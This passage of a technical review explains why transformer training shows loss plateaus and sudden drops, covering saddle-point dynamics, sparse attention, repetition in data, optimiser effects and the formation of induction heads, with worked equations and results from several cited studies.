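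The difficulty depends on how many patterns are possible. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs from 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. With 16 inputs, the models struggled most when each output depended on about half of them, where the number of choices is largest. With 32 inputs, they almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on only one input or on all of them. In a summary, Baherwani interprets this as a sign that training works like a search through the possible attention patterns.

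The second synthetic task used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row takes a colour that depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The right attention pattern is simple, but it becomes harder to find as the row gets longer. Baherwani and colleagues measured the plateau's length as the number of training steps before the loss first fell below 1.3, slightly less than the 1.39 that a model gets by guessing evenly among four colours.

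The plateau lengthened with the number of cells, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With a bias towards the correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length the researchers tested. Changing the number of rules or colours left the plateau roughly the same length, except where the task became too hard to learn. Because they kept the number of tokens in each batch constant, longer rows also meant fewer examples per batch, so the comparison mixes the effect of longer sequences with that of fewer examples. The bias removed the delay whichever was the cause.

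### More heads and other ways to combine positions

If training searches for a useful attention pattern, a model with more heads should have more chances to find it. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding heads consistently lowered the final loss on both synthetic tasks. With the model's width fixed, a version split into 128 one-dimensional heads learned the linear map quickly. It did worse on cellular automata, probably because each head needs some capacity to store information about the rules. Baherwani's summary compares the heads to lottery tickets, each with some chance of becoming the one the task needs. Having more heads could explain why larger Pythia models learn to copy earlier and more reliably, but larger models also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not vary the number of heads in Pythia separately.

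One layer was enough to learn the linear map, but models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. More layers helped with cellular automata when the model had to work out which of many rules applied.

Baherwani and colleagues also compared transformers with MLP-Mixer, which combines positions using a learned matrix that stays the same for every input. MLP-Mixer learned the linear map about ten times as fast as the transformer. The correct positions in that task are the same in every example, so MLP-Mixer can represent them directly in its matrix, while the transformer has to produce the pattern through its keys and queries. On cellular automata, MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer, probably because it had to learn the same three-cell window separately for every position.

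Five more architectures, including Mamba and RWKV, all did worse than the transformer on both tasks. When the linear map had 32 inputs, every architecture except MLP-Mixer stayed on the first plateau. Several of these models have no dot-product attention, the mechanism transformers use to compare positions. The bottleneck in this task therefore seems to be finding out which positions to combine, and attention is only one way to do that.

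Changing the training data can also make a capability appear earlier. In a smaller experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on synthetic sequences before training them on ordinary text. These models learned to complete a repeated word earlier than models that started with ordinary text, even when the extra training was counted. The results for numbered lists were inconsistent, and the researchers caution against firm conclusions because they used only four seeds.

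### Where the attention explanation stops

Even when a missing attention pattern is holding a model back, the model may have to learn something else before it can learn that pattern. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, studied a transformer that has to say whether a sequence contains a particular symbol, which it must discover from the training examples. The model has one attention head and a linear output layer, and it computes

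output = Σ β_i γ_i − 1,

where γ_i is the total attention on symbol i and β_i is the output layer's weight for that symbol. If the target symbol has β = 2, the others have β = 0, and the head attends only to the target whenever it is present, the output is 1 for sequences that contain the target and −1 for the rest.

The formula shows why attention can have trouble learning before the output layer does. The attention shares γ_i always add up to 1, so if every β_i is the same, the output is the same whatever the head attends to, and the gradient for the attention weights is zero. These weights get a useful gradient only once the output layer treats the symbols differently.

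Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that, for at least one target, training fails if it starts from uniform attention, updates attention once, and then fully trains the output layer. Training only the attention or only the output layer fails too. Training works if it updates the output layer once, then attention once, and then trains the output layer until it converges. When they trained both parts together, the output layer also moved first. Updating the output layer first also did best in most of their experiments on other tasks.

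This is consistent with the experiments of Gopalani and Hu, who supplied a finished pattern so the model did not have to learn it. But the time before a model learns the right pattern can include time its other layers need to produce a useful gradient. Speeding up learning in only the attention layer might therefore shorten a plateau less than supplying the pattern does.

The same analysis supports the idea that extra heads help. If the model has one head per possible symbol and each head already attends to its own symbol, it can learn the task by training only the output layer. Han and Ghoshdastidar also proved that if the output weights are not too large and the number of heads is below a certain multiple of the square root of the number of symbols, no fixed set of attention patterns works for every target.

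Baherwani and colleagues studied only elementary capabilities in Pythia models, all with fewer than a billion weights. In their synthetic tasks, the correct positions to attend to were the same for every input. They note that attention patterns that depend on the content of the text, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently.

Plateaus also occur in networks that have no attention to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work in which standard architectures learned parities in a sudden transition, after progress that the loss curve did not show. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) reports plateaus followed by rapid drops in fully connected and convolutional networks as well as in simplified self-attention models. In its examples, each network plateaued at a solution that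 needed only one unit (a neuron, convolutional kernel or attention head), then moved to a better one that needed two. The paper also notes that the same architecture can learn smoothly, with no plateau, if it starts from different weights.

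## Why learning is slow at first and then fast

The loss can plateau and then drop suddenly when a model has to learn two things whose effects multiply. If attention is spread over the wrong tokens, a better output layer barely lowers the loss, and if the output layer has learned nothing, better attention doesn't lower it either. Each part improves slowly until the other has made some progress. A model with only two weights behaves the same way, and its learning curve has an exact formula.

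### Two weights multiplied together

Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, u and v, and the correct output is 1. The loss is

L = (1 − uv)² / 2.

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which the weights move downhill continuously instead of in steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of its time corresponds to about 100 steps of ordinary gradient descent. Under gradient flow, the two weights change at the rates

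du/dt = v(1 − uv) and dv/dt = u(1 − uv).

Each rate contains the other weight as a factor, so a small v makes u learn slowly and a small u makes v learn slowly. If both weights start at the same small value e, they stay equal, and their product p = uv follows the equation for logistic growth:

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p).

The product reaches one half after about ln(1/e) units of time, which is 4.6 units for e = 0.01 and 6.9 units for e = 0.001. The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 2.2 units in both cases. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the wait but don't slow the rise. With e = 0.001, the loss starts at 0.5, is still about 0.4 after 5.8 units, and falls to 0.005 by 8.0 units.

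A model with a single weight w and the loss (1 − w)² / 2 has no plateau. Its weight moves at the rate 1 − w, which is highest at the start, and gets halfway to 1 in 0.7 units of time.

The plateau comes from the point u = v = 0. Both rates are zero there, so a model that started exactly there would never move, even though its loss is far from the minimum. The loss falls if both weights increase together, and it rises if one increases while the other decreases by the same amount. A point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others is called a saddle point.

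Near the saddle, uv is negligible and the equations reduce to du/dt = v and dv/dt = u. The sum of the weights then grows exponentially, doubling every 0.7 units of time, while the difference between them shrinks. This exponential growth explains both the flat stretch and the sudden drop. When uv doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the loss falls by only 0.0001, but when uv doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the loss falls from 0.32 to 0.18.

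With three weights multiplied together, the wait is much longer, because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If all three start at e, the wait is about 1/e units, or 100 units for e = 0.01 and 1,000 for e = 0.001. The product still rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in about 2 units. This case matters for transformers because an attention head multiplies the effects of its query, key and value weights.

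### Attention and output weights

Zucchet and colleagues, in *The emergence of sparse attention*, reduced a simple attention model to two variables that speed each other up in a similar way. The input is a sequence of T vectors, each with d random entries, and the correct output is W\*x_T, a fixed matrix applied to the last vector. The model has to learn the matrix and also that only the last position matters. Its output is

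y = W Σ α_t x_t,

where the attention weights α_t are the softmax of T scores. In a real transformer, the scores depend on the input, but here the scores are themselves trained weights, one per position.

Training starts with equal scores and with W at zero. Under gradient flow, the scores of the irrelevant positions then stay equal to one another, and W remains a multiple of W\*. Two numbers are therefore enough to describe the model. One is Δa, the gap between the last position's score and the others. The other is w, which measures how far W has moved towards W\* and reaches √d when the two matrices match. The attention on the last position is

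α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1) exp(−Δa)),

and the two variables change at the rates

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) [w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1))].

At the start, w = 0 and α = 1/T, so the output weights learn at the rate 1/(T√d). With 512 vectors of 64 entries each, this is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. The signal is weak because the relevant vector makes up only 1/512 of the average that the output weights receive. Attention doesn't learn yet, because every term in its equation contains w. Once w has grown a little, attention starts to shift towards the last position. This strengthens the signal to the output weights, and their growth strengthens the signal to attention.

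A small pull acts on the output weights from the beginning, so the starting point isn't exactly a saddle. The plateau in this model occurs mainly because that pull is weak, whereas the plateau in the two-weight example came from the small starting weights.

### How long the plateau lasts

To estimate the length of the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues approximated the equations near the starting point. With λ = 1/(T√d), they become

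dw/dt = λ(1 + Δa) and dΔa/dt = λw.

The solution is w = sinh(λt) and Δa = cosh(λt) − 1, and both functions grow exponentially once λt is large. The loss is then approximately ½(1 − λ sinh(2λt)). Setting this equal to 1 − ε times its initial value gives the escape time

T_ε = (T√d / 2) ln(εT√d).

The square root applies to d but not to T. The derivation in the paper's appendix gives the same formula with 2ε in place of ε inside the logarithm. That version is more accurate and makes the times below about 9% longer.

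Zucchet and colleagues used ε = 0.8 in their simulations, so the formula predicts when the loss will have fallen to a fifth of its initial value. For d = 64 and T = 512, T√d is 4,096 and the predicted time is 2,048 × ln(3,277), or about 16,600 units. For T = 256, it is 1,024 × ln(1,638), or about 7,600 units. Doubling the sequence length therefore multiplies the predicted time by about 2.2.

Zucchet and colleagues fitted the lengths of the simulated plateaus with the power law 1.51 d^0.49 T^0.99, which gives about 5,600 time units for T = 512 and 2,800 for T = 256. They report that the simulations closely match the scaling they derived. The fit does match the factor T√d in that scaling, but the logarithm makes the predicted plateaus two to three times too long.

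The approximation overestimates the wait because it leaves out most of the growth in attention. While α is small, it is roughly exp(Δa)/T, so the equations become dw/dt = λ exp(Δa) and dΔa/dt = λw exp(Δa). Dividing the second by the first and integrating gives Δa = w²/2. The time until both variables shoot upwards is then √(π/2) × T√d, or about 1.25 T√d, with no logarithm. This is about 5,100 units for T = 512 and 2,600 for T = 256, much closer to the simulations.

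By the same estimate, little of this progress is visible in the loss. With T = 512, w reaches 1 after about 3,500 units, more than two-thirds of the way through the plateau, but by then the loss has fallen by less than 0.1%.

The model also matches the experiments in which researchers supplied the right attention pattern. If α is fixed at 1 from the start, the loss falls to a fifth of its initial value in about 50 units, without a plateau. Fixing the output weights at their final values instead also speeds up learning, but far less, because attention still has to grow from 1/512, which takes about 530 units.

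The derivation assumes infinitely small steps, long sequences and large vectors. Zucchet and colleagues tested it by training the simplified model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, using T = d = 256, random initial weights and batches of 32 examples. The loss, attention and output weights closely followed the two-variable equations. These equations use the average loss over all possible sequences, so training and test loss are the same, and the plateau cannot be a delay between memorising and generalising.

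### Full transformers

Zucchet and colleagues then trained two-layer, four-head transformers on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant vector's position changed from one sequence to the next and an extra input marked the relevant vector. The loss still dropped sharply after a plateau, but the plateau's length depended differently on the task. The table gives the laws they fitted, with time measured in gradient-flow time for the simplified model and in training steps for the transformers.

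| Model and training method | Fitted plateau length | Effect of doubling T | Effect of doubling d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model, gradient flow | 1.51 d^0.49 T^0.99 | 2.0 times as long | 1.4 times as long |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 0.76 d^1.29 T^0.80 | 1.7 times as long | 2.4 times as long |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 1.45 d^1.31 T^0.57 | 1.5 times as long | 2.5 times as long |
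| One layer, one head, plain gradient descent | 6.42 d^1.44 T^1.07 | 2.1 times as long | 2.7 times as long |

The simplified model correctly predicts that longer sequences and larger vectors lengthen the plateau, but it underestimates the effect of vector size in transformers. On the harder versions of the task, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, made the plateau up to almost 100 times shorter than plain gradient descent did. Sequence length had less effect when the relevant vector stayed in the same place throughout training, so part of the delay comes from having to recognise the marker.

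### Repetition in the training data

Repeating data can shorten the plateau, and Zucchet and colleagues studied two forms of repetition. In the first, called in-context repetition, the relevant vector appears B times within the same sequence. Attention is uniform at the start, so the vector gets B times as much weight and both parts of the model learn faster.

The theory predicts an escape time proportional to T√d/B, again apart from a logarithm. The simulations of the simplified model gave

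plateau length = 1.51 T^0.99 B^−0.99 d^0.49,

so four copies make the plateau almost four times as short. For the two-layer transformers, the fitted law was

plateau length = 0.76 d^1.29 T^0.80 B^−0.80,

and four copies make it about three times as short. In both laws, B offsets T exactly, so repeating the relevant vector has the same effect as shortening the sequence.

The second form, cross-sample repetition, works across training examples. With probability p, the relevant vector is replaced by one particular vector that is the same every time. The model sees that vector often and quickly learns the right output for it. Attention to the last position then starts to grow earlier, which helps the model learn the correct output for all the other vectors. The fitted law for the simplified model was

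plateau length = 2.15 × (T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²))^1.02.

With d = 64, using the repeated vector half the time shortens the plateau by a factor of about four. Zucchet and colleagues also saw the speed-up when they tested the model on data without repetition. In full transformers, this form of repetition also helped, especially with larger vectors, but no power law fitted the results. This was partly because the loss curves changed shape, making it harder to tell when the plateau ended.

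Zucchet and colleagues saw similar effects in a recall task, where the model reads pairs of tokens and has to give the partner of a queried token. In-context repetition made learning up to four times as fast, and cross-sample repetition up to twice as fast. Without repetition, the time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long. They suggest that the exponent is so high because the model has to learn two sparse attention patterns together.

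Repetition also has drawbacks. In the simplified model, cross-sample repetition speeds up learning only in the medium term, and it slows the final stage because the model sees the other vectors less often. In the recall task, too much repetition led models to learn rules that failed on ordinary data. For instance, when the queried token appears several times in a sequence, the model can often find its partner by choosing the most frequent value. Training loss always fell sooner with repetition, but test accuracy could stay low, and with large amounts of repetition it began to rise only late in training. Repetition can therefore shorten the plateau in training loss but cause a delay in test accuracy that resembles grokking.

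### Several drops in a row

A model that has to learn several things can pass near several saddles, with a plateau at each one. A two-layer linear network trained from small weights learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) summarises this result. Before learning each pattern, the network has to escape a saddle, which takes time inversely proportional to the pattern's strength, so the plateau before a pattern half as strong lasts about twice as long.

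They also restate a 2025 result by Yedi Zhang and colleagues on linear attention. Each sequence contains examples of a new linear rule, and the model has to apply the rule to one more input. Each head's contribution is the product of its value, key and query weights, as in the example with three weights. When the weights start small, one head grows while the others stay near zero. The loss then levels off until the next head grows, so the loss curve looks like a staircase.

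With softmax attention, heads can start by attending to the same tokens and later specialize. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* follows three heads in a one-layer transformer. Each token in the data depends on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four, and the closest group has the most influence. In the run the paper describes, all three heads attended mainly to the closest group at t = 60. By t = 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by t = 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

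The researchers confirmed these stages by comparing the full model with models given only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions first approached those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model, and finally the 12-token model. The stages were clearest when the groups differed a lot in importance. When all three were equally important, the model learned one group first and then the other two together.

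The heads initially move together because they start with nearly the same weights and gradients. In a simplified regression version of the task, the researchers proved that identical heads converge on the most important position and use it jointly. Small differences between the heads grow at most exponentially, so the heads stay close for a time that depends on the logarithm of the initial difference. When the researchers set all the initial attention weights to zero, the heads remained identical and the model never learned a second pattern. In the simplified model, when one head diverges from the others, the remaining heads temporarily cancel the errors it causes.

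Smaller training sets also produced fewer stages. A model trained on 600 samples put most of its attention on the first two groups and very little on the third. With little data, a model can start to overfit before it learns the less important patterns.

Several heads can also specialise in a single drop, so having many heads to train does not by itself produce many plateaus. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) analyses a model that must solve several regression tasks at once. During a warm-up period, the loss falls slowly while each head gradually shifts towards one task. Then, in a short period, all the heads focus on their own tasks and the loss drops suddenly.

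Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, found that attention can also become less concentrated between stages. They studied a one-layer transformer on sequences in which each token either repeats the previous one or comes from a fixed distribution, with one token more common than the rest. Starting from small weights, the embedding and output layers first learn the overall token frequencies, while the query and key weights stay near zero. The model then reaches a second saddle, where the query and key weights obey

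dQ/dt = cK and dK/dt = cQ

along one direction. These are the equations for u and v near their saddle, multiplied by a constant c. The constant is larger when tokens repeat more often and zero when each token is independent of the last, in which case there is nothing for attention to learn.

As the query and key weights grow, attention concentrates on the most common token. Changes in the embeddings then weaken this preference, and small differences among the rarer tokens let the next cycle start. The time the model spends near each saddle grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the size of the initial weights. Chen and colleagues saw the same cycle in training on WikiText and TinyStories, two collections of ordinary English text, although their proofs cover only the synthetic data.

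### An optimiser that avoids the saddles

The length of these plateaus depends on how the optimiser turns gradients into steps. Dragutinović and colleagues studied Muon, a recent optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 models. Muon separates the update for each weight matrix into independent directions and takes a step of the same size in each, so a direction with a tiny gradient moves as fast as one with a large gradient.

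The theory uses spectral gradient flow, a simplified version of Muon with continuous updates and no momentum. In the example with two weights, it would make u and v each grow at a constant rate of 1. Their product would reach one half after about 0.7 units of time, whether the weights started at 0.01 or 0.001, and there would be no plateau.

Dragutinović and colleagues proved that in the linear attention model, spectral gradient flow doesn't pass through the saddles and learns all the heads at the same time. The proof assumes that the initial weights already line up with the main directions of variation in the data and that there are as many heads as directions. In linear networks, spectral gradient flow also reverses the order of learning. All patterns grow at the same speed, so the weaker ones are complete first.

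Avoiding the saddles can make the final model worse. In one experiment, two-layer softmax transformers were trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested on steps of −2. The transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent handled these almost as well as steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon did badly. The transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent relied mostly on one head, whereas the one trained with Muon used both heads more equally and learned the steps more separately.

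Changing the order of the training data didn't fix this, but making the weights learn in a particular order helped. This supports the idea that learning in stages can lead a model to find structure shared by different cases. The experiment is small, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open whether the same happens in large language models.

### How much depends on small initial weights

The saddle explanation works best when the initial weights are small. If u and v both start at 0.5, their product reaches one half in 0.55 time units and the loss falls steadily, with no plateau. The proofs for linear attention and for the focus-and-dilution cycle assume small initial weights, so we can conclude little from them about a model that starts far from the saddle. In the experiments on incremental learning, smaller initial attention weights also made learning slower.

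The delay in Zucchet and colleagues' model doesn't rely on small initial weights in the same way. Attention starts out uniform, so the relevant vector's signal is weak in a long sequence whatever the size of the output weights. Their simulations showed the same plateau with random output weights of ordinary size. Larger initial weights might therefore remove some plateaus but not this one.

### Small gradients from the softmax

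Another explanation is that the softmax slows learning when a head puts almost no weight on the right token. A small change in an attention score changes the corresponding weight α by α(1 − α) times as much. This factor is at most 0.25 and only about 0.002 when α is 1/512, so the gradient that would correct the weight is very small.

In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) traced plateaus to this effect using images made of two handwritten digits and two pictures of clothing. The model has to classify the top-right clothing if the digits match and the bottom-left clothing otherwise, and it receives feedback only on the final classification. Choosing one of the two pictures at random gives an accuracy of 40–55%. Vision transformers learned to classify the clothing but then stalled near this accuracy, often for hundreds of epochs, before accuracy suddenly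 jumped. With some seeds, they never improved within 1,000 epochs. A ResNet, which has no attention, learned both parts of the task immediately.

Linear probes showed that the stalled transformer had already identified the digits. It hadn't learned to use them to choose a picture, and its attention was on the wrong tokens. A higher learning rate didn't help, because parts of the gradient were already large while the parts needed to correct attention were tiny.

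They then changed the softmax to make those gradients larger. One method starts with a low softmax temperature, which makes the attention weights more concentrated, and raises it during training. Another, NormSoftmax, rescales the attention scores when they are too similar. It was the most effective. These changes shortened training and made more runs succeed. They also led to earlier jumps in a language model trained on Wikipedia.

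These results show that the softmax can lengthen a plateau but isn't necessary for one, since Gopalani and Hu found long plateaus with linear attention, which has no softmax. The two explanations are compatible. In Zucchet and colleagues' equation for attention, the factor α(1 − α) multiplies a term that is zero until the output weights start to learn. Linear attention lacks this factor but multiplies the query, key and value weights, so it still has a saddle.

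The two-variable model starts with uniform attention, so it does not cover the plateau that Hoffmann and colleagues observed. In their experiments, the transformer had already learned part of the task and had to move its attention away from the wrong tokens. This plateau can last even though the output layer is already useful.

### Whether attention always learns second

In Zucchet and colleagues' model, output weights have to start learning before attention can. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved a similar result for detecting a symbol in a sequence, and they looked for this order in six tasks. When they trained the output weights and attention together on the symbol task with 50 possible symbols, attention began to change noticeably at about step 31 and had almost settled by step 127. The output weights had already begun to separate the target symbol from the others.

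Attention also started later in four of the other five tasks. In the fifth, the model reads a string of a's and b's and must decide whether the pairs "ab" and "ba" together occur an even number of times, which is true exactly when the first and last letters match. In that task, the output layer led only briefly, and attention settled first.

The three-phase schedule from the proof (output layer, attention, output layer again) matched joint training on five of the six tasks. The final phase wasn't always needed for correct answers. In the symbol task, accuracy was already 100% after the first two updates, though the training loss was still 0.47.

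The exception was a task that required the model to check whether two unknown symbols were both present. Joint training reached 99% accuracy, the three-phase schedule 93%, and training attention alone 94%. This model had four heads and random initial output weights, and Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads may have favoured a target symbol by chance. Attention could then get a useful gradient before the output layer had learned. They expect the order of learning to matter most in narrow, shallow models, and they leave open how many heads a model needs before attention can learn first.

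## How induction heads form

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, and neither helps much without the other. Researchers have studied how this pair forms in language models with billions of weights and in networks small enough to analyse exactly.

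### The two-head circuit

Suppose a text contains a token A followed by B, and A later appears again. The circuit predicts B in three steps.

1. A head in an early layer, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at B now records that A came just before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head compares its query, a vector that represents A, with a key vector at each earlier position. The key at B carries the identity of A, so the two match and the head attends to B.
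3. The induction head copies the identity of B into its output, which raises the score of B as the next token.

An ordinary transformer needs two attention layers for this, because the vector at B contains no information about A until an earlier layer adds it.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs the model has never seen together. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens shown twice. On the second pass, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score. The researchers also saw evidence in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, of a second route to the same behaviour. In this route, the earlier head finds the previous A and passes on its position, and the later head looks one place further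 along.

### A bump in the loss of language models

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers at many points in training. They measured how much better a model predicts text as it reads more of it, which they call in-context learning. They calculated this by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th.

In models with more than one layer, the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. At 0.15 nats, the typical probability of the correct token is 1.16 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th, and at 0.4 nats it is 1.5 times as high. The difference then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes. For the large models, the change came about 1–2% of the way through training.

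Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form them, never developed much in-context learning.

The loss is already falling before induction heads form, with no flat plateau. As they form, the curve shows a small bump where the loss falls more steeply than just before or just after. Olsson and colleagues report that this is the only part of training where the curve isn't convex, meaning the only time improvement speeds up instead of slowing down. By the loss curve alone, the change doesn't count as abrupt learning. The loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, and the model can improve on most of them without an induction head.

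The change is clearer in individual tokens. Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on the tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. During the window, it changed in two ways that an induction head would produce. It fell sharply on the last part of a repeated "The Dursleys", and it rose on "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because the model now predicted that "Dursley" would follow "Mrs" again.

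### Whether induction heads cause the improvement

Two things that happen at the same time may share a cause without one producing the other. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head's key at position j is a mixture of the keys for that position and the one before it:

k_j → s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1},

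where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. A key can now include the previous token without any help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual.

They also removed individual heads from trained small models and measured how much in-context learning remained. In small models made only of attention layers, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the window to the end of training. In small models that also had feed-forward layers, removing these heads reduced in-context learning, but they were less sure that the heads accounted for most of it. They did not run these experiments on their full-scale models. They graded their own evidence as follows.

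| Claim | Small models with attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads provide some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads provide most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses only about 15 snapshots of training for the large models, so events happening at the same time are weaker evidence there. The paper also describes a rival explanation, in which the window when induction heads form may be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. Large models may then form many other useful combinations besides induction heads.

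Later work gives some support to that caution. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that a different set of heads is responsible when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured a broader skill, so both findings can be right.

### A true plateau in a small task

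The loss does go flat in a small task that a model can solve only with an induction head. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on such a task. Each sequence contains two images, each followed by its label, and then a query image from the same class as one of the two. The model must give that class's label. The images are handwritten characters from 50 classes, and each sequence draws its two labels at random from a set of five, so a character has no fixed label for the model to memorize.

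The loss first settles at ln 2, about 0.69, with an accuracy of about 50%. Guessing evenly among all five labels would give a loss of 1.61 and an accuracy of 20%. So at this plateau, the model gives equal probability to the two labels in the sequence. Later the loss falls to nearly zero and accuracy reaches 99.99%, as induction heads form in the second layer.

All eight heads in the second layer came to act as induction heads to some degree. With only the strongest head, the trained model still got about 98% of answers right. Accuracy was almost the same with only that head removed, because the other seven together could replace it. Removing one head at a time can therefore make an important head look unimportant. When Singh and colleagues allowed only one of the eight heads to work throughout training, every head they tried eventually learned the task, but more slowly than all eight together.

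### Three subcircuits that have to grow together

Singh and colleagues then asked which parts of the circuit cause the delay. They used clamping, which holds an intermediate result at its correct value from the first step of training while the rest of the network learns. Clamping acts on activations, the numbers the network computes for each input, so it can separate steps of the computation that share weights. Gopalani and Hu did something similar when they froze a trained attention pattern. To keep the circuit simple, Singh and colleagues used only the strongest second-layer head.

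| Held at correct values | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | The rest | Much the same shape |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
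| The first layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

From these curves they identify three subcircuits:

- Subcircuit A is in the first layer. It attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- Subcircuit B matches the induction head's query to the right key.
- Subcircuit C copies the label from the input to the output.

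Earlier work focused on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy to learn. The table shows that copying also delays the others, since supplying it shortens both the plateau and the drop.

The change is sharp because the circuit's output depends on the product of the three. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with three vectors a, b and c and the loss

L = ½ Σ (a\*_i b\*_j c\*_k − a_i b_j c_k)²,

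where the starred vectors are the correct values and the sum runs over all i, j and k. This is the earlier example of three multiplied weights with vectors in place of single numbers, and it has the same long wait and sudden drop. If c already has its final value, a and b still have to wait for each other, but for less time. If b and c are both in place, a learns fastest at the beginning and the plateau disappears.

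The subcircuits also explain why changes in the data delay the drop. Adding character classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels greatly slowed the learning of copying but not matching. Either change lengthened the full model's plateau.

The evidence is causal because Singh and colleagues intervened in training instead of only observing it. It is strongest for matching and copying, which they trained in isolation. They inferred the role of the first layer from how much faster the rest learned once they supplied it. The networks are also tiny, which they name as a limitation.

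### Three numbers out of thousands

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, built a minimal model of how an induction head forms. It uses the same kind of task, with pairs of items and labels followed by a query, and a small attention-only network. The model describes the induction head with three parameters that set the attention scores directly, rather than tracking every weight. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, summarise the explanation, which is that stacking several nonlinear operations makes the loss landscape rugged and so leads to long plateaus followed by a sharp drop. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports that the induction head emerges in a single phase of learning in the simplest version of the task.

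Reddy chose the three parameters by hand, but Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived them from the training rule in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They simplified a two-layer transformer by concatenating each layer's output with its input instead of adding them. If the vectors for items and labels have D entries, this model has 28D² weights, or about 115,000 for D = 64. They proved that if the weights start at zero and are trained on the average loss over all possible data, they can move in only 19 directions, whatever the size of the model.

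In experiments, only three of the 19 were large at the end of training:

- how strongly each label attends to the item just before it, in the first layer
- how strongly the query attends to the label of the matching item, in the second layer
- how strongly the retrieved label reaches the output

These correspond to Reddy's three parameters and closely match subcircuits A, B and C. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed at almost the same time, though slightly sooner.

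With only these three left to learn, the researchers could prove the order in which they grow. The output strength grows first. Before attention has learned anything, the second layer returns the average of everything in the context. That average contains a little of the right label, so passing some of it on lowers the loss. The right label's share is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of item-label pairs, so this stage takes time proportional to N. The second layer's attention can learn only after that. Its gradient is smaller because the untrained first layer also returns an average, which dilutes the item the second layer has to match. The two dilutions multiply, so the gradient is proportional to 1/N² and the time grows as N². The first layer's attention grows last, and does so quickly once the other two are in place.

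Doubling the number of pairs in a long context therefore makes the whole circuit take about four times as long to form. Zucchet and colleagues had measured a similar exponent, 2.25, on their recall task. The order of learning agrees with Han and Ghoshdastidar's result that an output layer has to start learning before attention gets a useful gradient. The proof assumes zero initial weights, mutually orthogonal items and labels, and a query that always refers to the last pair. In experiments with random queries, the circuit also formed from the same three parameters.

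### Predicting when the heads appear

For language models trained on ordinary text, Aoyama and colleagues looked for a formula that gives the time of formation before training starts. They trained models of the GPT-2 type on one billion tokens of English web text, going through the text only once. They varied the batch size B and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). For each run they took the moment when the best head's attention to the correct token began to climb. The fitted law for the number of training steps is

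U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62).

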